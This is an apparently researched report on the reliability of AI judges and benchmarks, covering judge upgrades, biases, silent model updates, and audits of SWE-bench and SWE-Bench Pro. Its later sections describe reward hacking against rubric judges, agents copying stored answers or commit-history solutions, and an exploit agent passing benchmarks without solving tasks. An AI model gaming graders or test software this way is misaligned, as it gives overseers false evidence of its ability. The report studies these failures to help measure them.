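Six of the newer judges were more lenient than the ones they replaced, four were stricter, and one result was unclear. These counts don't give the odds that a new judge will be more lenient, because the studies used different material and some replacements also changed the size of the model. Still, they don't support the belief that newer judges are stricter. Claude Sonnet's strictness changed in one direction at one upgrade and in the other direction at the next, so even a team that knows a model family's history can't predict how the next upgrade will change it.

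Zhang and Yang suggest that whether scores rise or fall depends on the old judge's mistakes. The old Qwen had scored sound proposals too low, so correcting this raised the average, while the old Gemma had scored flawed ones too high, so correcting that lowered it. This fits their two cases, but it can't fully explain the essay results, because Sonnet 4.5 was already stricter than the human markers and Sonnet 4.6's scores were even further from theirs.

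If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' scores would drop by an average of 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed the average drop almost entirely but left much of the error on individual essays, as in the Qwen case. Across all the judges, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160.

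A team that picks its new judge by correlation with human scores could miss a shift in average scores, because adding 100 points to every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

### Accuracy and bias across versions

Newer judges might be more accurate even if they aren't consistently stricter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using eight judges on four sets of human-labelled examples. Four of the judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

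Eighteen tests compared each judge with the next one up. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a reliable gain. It appeared on two of the four datasets, including LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The tests may have missed small gains, but a team that upgraded from M2 to M2.7 had little reason to expect a noticeably better judge.

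A new version of the judge model can also make an existing prompt work worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive models at grading, from 0 to 3, how well passages answered search queries. With a direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% on one dataset. With a prompt that broke the task into rubric questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39% to 45%.

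Overall accuracy can hide many changed verdicts. Yu and colleagues report a 28% loss of previously correct grades when GPT-5 Mini replaced its predecessor under the direct prompt. The size of the drop in agreement implies that this is a share of all grades, and that newly correct grades offset about a quarter of the losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of grades wrong that version 3.1 had got right.

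Some of the new mistakes were grades that were too low, and others were too high. For the Gemini Flash models under the rubric prompt, a third of the newly wrong grades came from treating slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and another 14% came from giving too much credit to passages that only mentioned the topic. In 18%, the model's reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it, which resembles Mistral's trouble turning an assessment into a score.

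Other tests look for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the two answers a judge compares. When Yang and colleagues swapped the answers on LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts and the MiniMax judges changed 12–15%. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release and the most accurate judge on PandaLM, changed 14.7%, the highest rate among the four MiniMax versions.

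Results for other model families are just as uneven. *Reliability without Validity* showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first-listed answer's win rate was from 50%.

| Judges, from older to newer | Departure from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 | 4.5, 5.3, 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | 4.7, 5.0, 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2, 3.8 |
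| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8, 1.5 |

If the support team shows the judge a March reply and an April reply side by side, their order can affect the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in five languages, judges on average favoured the first answer in every language and on every criterion. Always listing April's reply first would therefore tend to make the new agent look better, and replacing the judge could enlarge or shrink that advantage. This bias can't affect a judge that grades one attempt at a time.

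Judges also differ in how much they favour longer answers. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. If an agent's replies have grown longer, swapping one of these judges for the other would change how much the added length raises its score.

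### Why a jury of judges adds little

A team can try to make each replacement matter less by taking a majority vote of several judges. This works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. Five judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues measured how correlated a judge's errors are by asking the same judge for several verdicts on each item. On their scale, 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always all right or all wrong together. The correlation on LLMBar was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By their formula, at a correlation of 0.7, the majority of five votes that are each 80% accurate would be right about 81% of the time, a gain of less than one point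 over a single vote. In the experiment, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Those juries repeated a single model. Mixing models from different companies helps more, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine judges from seven model families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

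effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best of them reached 71.8% alone. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The panel outperformed its average member, whose accuracy was about 67.5%, so a panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best.

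*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median score of several judges on seven sets of graded work. The median did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives shared training data, model families and later training as reasons that judges' errors are related. If the judges are all too lenient toward confident claims of success, for example, adding more of them will produce a larger majority for the same wrong verdict.

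### Changes that nobody announces

A team can also get a new judge without choosing one. Most teams use a judge through another company's interface, and that company can change the model or the software around it without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model described in a company's documents may then differ from the one customers are using. Earlier results remain on file, with nothing to show which version of the judge produced them.

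*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes in 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single word or word fragment from each service, along with the probabilities the model assigned to it. Sudden shifts in those probabilities revealed 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services (about 15%). Of these changes, 34 involved models whose files are public, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked two of the providers about the changes. Both declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

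These are suspected changes to the services, and a small shift in probabilities may not change any verdict. The study shows that a fixed model name doesn't guarantee a fixed judge, but it doesn't show how often this changes a score. Choosing a dated version helps, though Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can still change how it runs that version. The version may also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the essay study, after it had graded the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. To prepare for these changes, teams can keep a set of labelled anchors and regularly check the judge against them.

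### Changing only the judge's prompt

Changing a judge's prompt can shift scores more than changing its model. Li compared the two changes on the same chat answers and summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash raised the average helpfulness score of the chat answers by 0.064 on a 0-to-1 scale. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower mark in borderline cases reduced the average by 0.152. For the overall quality of summaries, the new model raised the average by 0.048 and the new prompt lowered it by 0.230.

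That prompt was meant to be stricter, so a large effect is unsurprising. But judgments can also change when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two equivalent sets of instructions. On all four tasks, judges agreed with themselves less across the two wordings than when they answered the identical prompt twice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an equivalent prompt reversed the judge's usual preference in 5 of 20 cases, though this test covered only ten questions and two judges.

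Other judges have been more consistent. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had a Qwen judge classify 299 conversations under two prompts. The second prompt changed the output format and asked for the reasoning before the verdict, but kept the same categories. The judge gave the same verdict under both prompts 92% of the time, while its agreement with other models ranged from 77% to 90%. Changing the model changed more verdicts than changing the prompt did, perhaps because both prompts used the same standard for a verdict.

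The average score can also stay flat when a new prompt changes many verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, varied the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers. Rerunning the same judge moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. One new prompt, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, lowered the score by 4.09 points. Another told the judge to put accuracy first. The share of outcomes it changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in a rerun, yet the overall score barely moved.

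## Agents that learn what their grader rewards

An agent can also earn a higher score from an unchanged grader without doing better work, by producing more of whatever earns credit. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training.

An agent's score can rise in three ways without the agent getting better at its task. A developer can train the model on a grader's verdicts. A team can reword the model's instructions until the judge passes more attempts. Or the agent can exploit a flaw in the test software and get a pass without doing the task. A more accurate judge may help in the first two cases, but not in the third if the agent never has to satisfy the judge.

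### Training on medical and science rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of its criteria that a judge marked as met. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

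A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of them used in training, graded the answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

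| Training run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two in three new credits were ones no panel member would have given. The model's medical answers did improve at first, with the panel's score rising from 0.25 to 0.38, but that score then slipped to 0.36. The weak judge's score was at or near its highest at the end of training, so someone watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

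HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

The rising percentages could exaggerate the growth of gaming. Suppose 39 of every 100 new credits are false at first. If the number of false credits stays at 39 while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the false share rises to 65%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. In the medical study, though, the panel and HealthBench scores fell, so more than a slowdown in learning was involved.

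Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak medical judge, showed a similar rise of about 25 points. When compared with human experts on other models' answers, the weak judge was only about 3 to 7 points less accurate than the panel members, on a 100-point scale. A judge that looks only slightly worse on ordinary answers can therefore be a much worse target for training.

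### Three ways the judge gave too much credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They used AI models to describe and sort the errors, which fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion in the study required an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The answers in this table are invented to show how a judge could wrongly credit that criterion.

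| Error | Share of cases | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but doesn't mention thinner blood |
| Implicit content counted as explicit | 34.6% | Says that a lower blood count is common in pregnancy, leaving the judge to supply the reason |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Says that pregnancy changes the circulation |

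Every judge had instructions to reject a criterion if any required part was missing, so the first error was a failure to follow them. In effect, the judge applied a looser rubric than the written one, and training gave the model more chances to benefit from this leniency.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. Apparently, the model could raise its score just by giving more answers with the same faults.

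### When even a good judge prefers the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish judge failure, in which the judge misapplies the rubric, from rubric-design failure, in which the rubric leaves out something important. To test for rubric-design failure, they had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

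The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as particular facts, warnings or formatting, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of required content that the model supplied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became almost three times as long. On HealthBench, which gives more weight to avoiding faults (about 22%), the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, though the researchers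 did not test it by changing the weights.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. They also rated factual correctness by the number of errors, so a long answer could score lower than a short one with the same share of false statements. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. A patient may still be worse off with five false statements than with two, but the ratings don't show that a larger share of the model's statements became false.

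The two failures need different fixes. A better judge can stop giving credit for an explanation that is missing, but it should still give credit for a required fact even when the answer is bloated. In the medical runs, the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality. Fixing the rest would require changes to the rubric, such as penalties for false or irrelevant content.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

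Checking every answer with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no judge. This signal, the self-internalization gap, measures how closely a model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when given the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

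gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles at each step. If the average is −1.0 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means the model has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. They were much better than the model's ordinary answers throughout the weak-judge runs. In the medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 and never scored the ordinary answers above 0.38.

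Across the four main runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, the signal peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell. Its peak was within 100 training steps of the panel's peak in every run, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

The signal can't reveal rubric-design failure, though, because it treats answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. In the strong medical run, the signal kept improving until the end, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide to outside testers.

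### More convincing wrong answers

Mathematics makes gaming easier to measure because each problem has a known answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the answer key. Training then favoured the answers the model had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors that the judge could miss.

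After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores were no more inflated than before. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from training in general.

The earlier formula for the observed pass rate explains the result. Accuracy stayed fixed, but the pass rate rose because the judge's FPR on the model's answers increased, from 65% to 91% in one run. The model's wrong answers had become harder for the unchanged judge to detect.

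Other judges also accepted more wrong answers after the agent's training. For a larger Qwen model, the share accepted rose from 57% to 77%. When Zhou required approval from judges in three model families, the panel's false positive rate still rose from 44% to 65% on average. These judges were much smaller than those in the medical study, but that study's panel would also undercount the gaming if it missed the same errors as the training judge.

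Changing how the judge worked helped more than adding judges. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This method requires a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, it made the smallest judge worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

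*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 pairings of small models and judges on the same kind of mathematics problems. The table shows what happened to a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 150 training steps.

| Source of reward | True accuracy | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 61% to 43% | 78% to 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B judge | 61% to 44% | 65% to 93% |
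| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |
| Correct answers, no judge | 61% to 65% | Not applicable |

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The model got these numbers right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but no pairing produced a clear gain in accuracy.

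Wang's control experiment suggests that the judges caused the 1.5B model's lack of progress. On a larger set of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy by 5.4 points. A smaller 0.5B model did not detectably improve even with that reward, so its flat accuracy doesn't show that a judge was the cause.

### When training did not produce gaming

A flaw in a judge doesn't always lead to gaming. In Zhou's experiments, training on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered well, did not inflate the judge's scores. Training a Gemma model on mathematics inflated them in three of five runs, though all five used the same procedure.

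In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a special format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the special format in the health data. The researchers suggest that those features were too rare for the model to find in the time available.

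Where gaming did appear, it reduced the benefit of training and sometimes left the model worse than before. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its score to 36.1. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessings, both slightly above its score before training.

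Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, help explain why some flaws go unexploited. Their judges sometimes accepted junk answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such an answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. With 256 responses in each training step:

expected rewarded junk answers per step = 256 × how often the model writes it × the judge's FPR for it

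Suppose a judge accepts one kind of junk answer 90% of the time, but the model writes it in only 0.1% of its responses. That gives 0.23 rewarded answers per step. A second kind, which the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model writes in 2% of its responses, gives 3.1. The model will probably learn to write the second kind sooner, even though the judge accepts the first kind at a higher rate.

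The untrained model wrote junk of any kind in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its early training. They then ran 36 main experiments, including three controls without planted junk, and gaming appeared in 12. In all 12, the first kind of junk to spread had the highest expected number of rewards, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. No gaming appeared in the controls, with the most robust judge, or on easy problems, where honest answers often earned the reward and junk gained little advantage.

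These null results show that auditing the judge alone isn't enough to predict what a model will learn. They are weaker evidence that a particular flaw is safe, because the models were small and the runs short. A more capable agent might produce a rare behaviour more often, and a longer run might give an agent enough time to find it.

### Tuning prompts against a judge

There is little controlled evidence on human teams that tune prompts against a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated version of this tuning from work on contracts and legal compliance, in which one AI model rewrote an agent's prompt and a judge scored the results.

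In one case, the judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's. The optimiser detected that explanations containing certain terms were more likely to pass, so it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems. A person could easily do the same by reading failed explanations and adding the missing terms to the prompt, believing that this made the explanations clearer.

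In a more encouraging case that Wahi reports, the optimiser was run on 100 contract tasks and raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 it could see and by 10.5 points on the 19 it couldn't. Wahi considers this reasonable evidence of a general improvement. But 10.5 points on 19 tasks is two more passes, and a rerun without any changes could move the result by one. A judge also graded both groups, so a phrase that it scored highly could have raised both pass rates. Hidden tasks can show that a gain extends to new cases without showing that the judge is right to reward it.

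Judges can still guide a team to a better prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a logic task on which one prompt reached 100% accuracy and another 85.2%. The judge tended to prefer the better prompt, and when the answers differed, it could check which was correct. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) compared judges' decisions with a fixed measure of accuracy and found that the judges gave weak guidance on both of its datasets.

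### Exploiting the test software

Some agents in Wahi's early tests found saved answers in their workspace and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract tasks, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed access to the answers. One task had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce, so the perfect score was a sign that the agents had not solved every task honestly.

Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks. It scored about 100% on six of them without solving a single task. This shows that the test software could be exploited, but it doesn't show that the models on the public leaderboards earned their scores in the same way. A separate audit, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found implementation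 flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined, including one that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Such a result is almost no evidence of how well an agent does the work the benchmark is supposed to measure. An agent that passes because the grading software is faulty may not have attempted the task at all, whereas a model that learns to score well with a medical judge must at least write an answer, and some of what it learns may help a patient.

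### When an agent learns to show its evidence

An agent is harder to classify when the rubric changes its behaviour in a way that might also help users. Suppose the support team adds a criterion that the agent must quote the order record that justifies a refund. After training, many more replies contain a quotation. The agent does this to earn credit, but that doesn't make it gaming, because the team wrote the criterion to encourage this behaviour.

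The change is an improvement if the agent now looks up orders it used to guess about, because its refunds should be right more often. It can also be an improvement if the agent always checked the record but never showed it, because a customer or reviewer can now verify the same refunds. The agent is gaming the judge if it quotes something that doesn't support the refund, or invents a quotation, and the judge gives credit because a quotation is present.

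Both can happen in the same 100 replies:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a quotation | 20 | 90 |
| Replies whose quotation supports the refund | 19 | 45 |
| Correct refunds | 65 | 65 |

A judge that only looks for a quotation would report a 70-point gain, while one that checks the quotation against the order would report a 26-point gain. The other 44 points come from gaming. The 26 replies whose quotations match the order are easier to verify, which is a benefit, but the agent is no better at issuing refunds.

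Researchers who train agents to search the web face this problem when they reward citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives one score for whether a citation leads to a real source that the agent retrieved and another for whether that source supports the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also combines the two, giving 60% of its citation reward to content and 40% to structure. An answer with perfectly structured citations that supported nothing could still earn 40% of that reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) is stricter, requiring the cited pages to support each step and the steps to connect to the final answer.

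Evidence is also more useful when someone has a reason to challenge it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI models argued for answers before a judge. Selecting for persuasiveness made the judge more accurate when two models debated opposite sides. With a single adviser and no opponent, the same selection made advisers with the wrong answer more persuasive relative to those with the right one.

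The medical study's result on safety advice is hard to classify. Its rubrics rewarded advice such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider, and the share of this advice that the model supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet judges without the rubric rated the model's answers slightly lower for safety than before. Some patients may have needed the extra warnings, and others may have received a stock sentence that told them nothing. Someone would have to read the answers to check whether each warning fitted the patient's question.

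## Corrections to a test and changes that only raise scores

A team has good reason to change a grader that its agent is gaming or that keeps failing good work. Either change makes new scores hard to compare with old ones and leaves outsiders unsure whether the team fixed the test or just raised its scores.

A correction is a change to a grader that brings its verdicts closer to an independent standard, such as the decisions of experts who read the same run records without seeing the grader's verdicts. Inflation is a change that raises scores without bringing the verdicts closer to that standard. When verdicts are pass or fail, each changed verdict either removes an error or adds one, so:

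change in errors = verdicts changed wrongly − verdicts changed rightly

Suppose a new rubric turns 12 of the support agent's 100 attempts from failures into passes. The score rises by 12 points whether or not the experts agree with the new passes. If they agree with 9, the grader makes 6 fewer errors than before and the change is a correction. If they agree with only 3, the grader makes 6 more errors and the change is inflation.

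A correction lowers scores when it removes wrong passes. It can also make the total less accurate, as when the support team fixed its wrong failures but not its wrong passes. Correcting only one agent's results can also distort comparisons. Suppose agents A and B each pass 50 of 100 attempts, and the grader has wrongly failed eight attempts by each. If A's developer reviews only A's failures and corrects those eight, A scores 58% and B still scores 50%. Experts would agree with all eight changed verdicts, but A leads only because nobody corrected B's wrong failures.

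### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to correct an earlier test. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used the tests that maintainers had written for their own bug fixes, and some of those tests failed other correct fixes. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, kept 500, and released them with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many faults remained after that review. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged.

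| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test demands an unstated detail of the code | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker Pylint import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions |
| Test checks for extra behaviour | 18.8% | Tests for the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |
| Total | 59.4% | |

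The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark that is faulty, which is a misreading. There are 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left for improvement.

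The audit provides much less evidence about lenient tests, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. Incorrect patches that passed the tests would mostly be among the other 362 problems. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected many that had passed.

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. An overly strict test therefore fails an agent that works out a correct fix but passes one that remembers the original.

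To measure how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 was given the answers, a judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another one, SWE-Bench Pro, instead of repairing the 82 problems, so nobody's score rose. The Decoder suggests OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since leaked answers can inflate rivals' scores, particularly those of open-source models. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model.

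### SWE-Bench Pro and the timing of an audit

SWE-Bench Pro, made by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark.

An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

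Most of the faults would cause correct work to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two. But some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. The two reviews differed most on this fault, so the number of wrong passes is less certain than the number of wrong failures.

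The top score is hard to reconcile with these findings. In the agent review, about 170 of the 200 broken tasks had strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. An agent that failed all 170 could score at most 76.7%, but the best score was 80.3%, so the top agent must have passed at least 26 or so of them. A capable agent may sometimes guess an unstated requirement, or it may have seen the answer. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, the log of past code changes.

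Faulty tests that stay the same can't by themselves produce a 57-point rise. The agents or their harnesses must have changed, and the changes could include skill, memory and a better way of finding the answer. We can't tell from the two pass rates how much each contributed.

OpenAI published its audit on 8 July and released GPT-5.6 the next day (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, and suggested that this gap might explain the audit's timing.

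The timing is a fair reason to question OpenAI's motives, but it is weak evidence about whether the tests are faulty. Other people had already found the faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published the day after OpenAI recommended the test in February, audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found many lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another test required a "not one of" operator to behave like "one of", so a correct solution would fail. Random sampling gives tasks that agents usually pass the same chance of selection as any other task, which may be why leniency was prominent in this audit and not in OpenAI's.

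In May, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported on a competing test that ranked the models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 70%. DeepSWE's maker had an interest in the comparison. In June, before OpenAI had published any audit, Artificial Analysis replaced the faulty SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The change helped OpenAI by raising GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 76, past Claude Opus 4.8.

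Motive matters more for what a company chooses to audit. A developer could audit only the tests on which it trails, publish only true findings, and still end up with a set of tests that favors it. The 15.4-point gap between Fable 5 and Sol is about 113 tasks. At least 200 tasks are broken, so they could account for all of the gap or none of it. Scores on the 531 tasks that the agent review did not call broken would show how much of the gap remains, and would be more useful than any argument about the date.

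### MultiChallenge: a new judge and new rubrics together

MultiChallenge, another Scale benchmark, tests whether a model can keep track of a long conversation, for example by remembering an earlier instruction or revising its own draft correctly. For each task, a person wrote one yes-or-no question about the model's last reply, and a judge answers it.

Gupta and Siegel (2026) announced in *MultiChallenge Update* that Scale had switched the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised about 54 tasks, tightening some questions and removing cases where several different replies could count as correct. Agreement between the judge and human raters rose by more than 5 percentage points.

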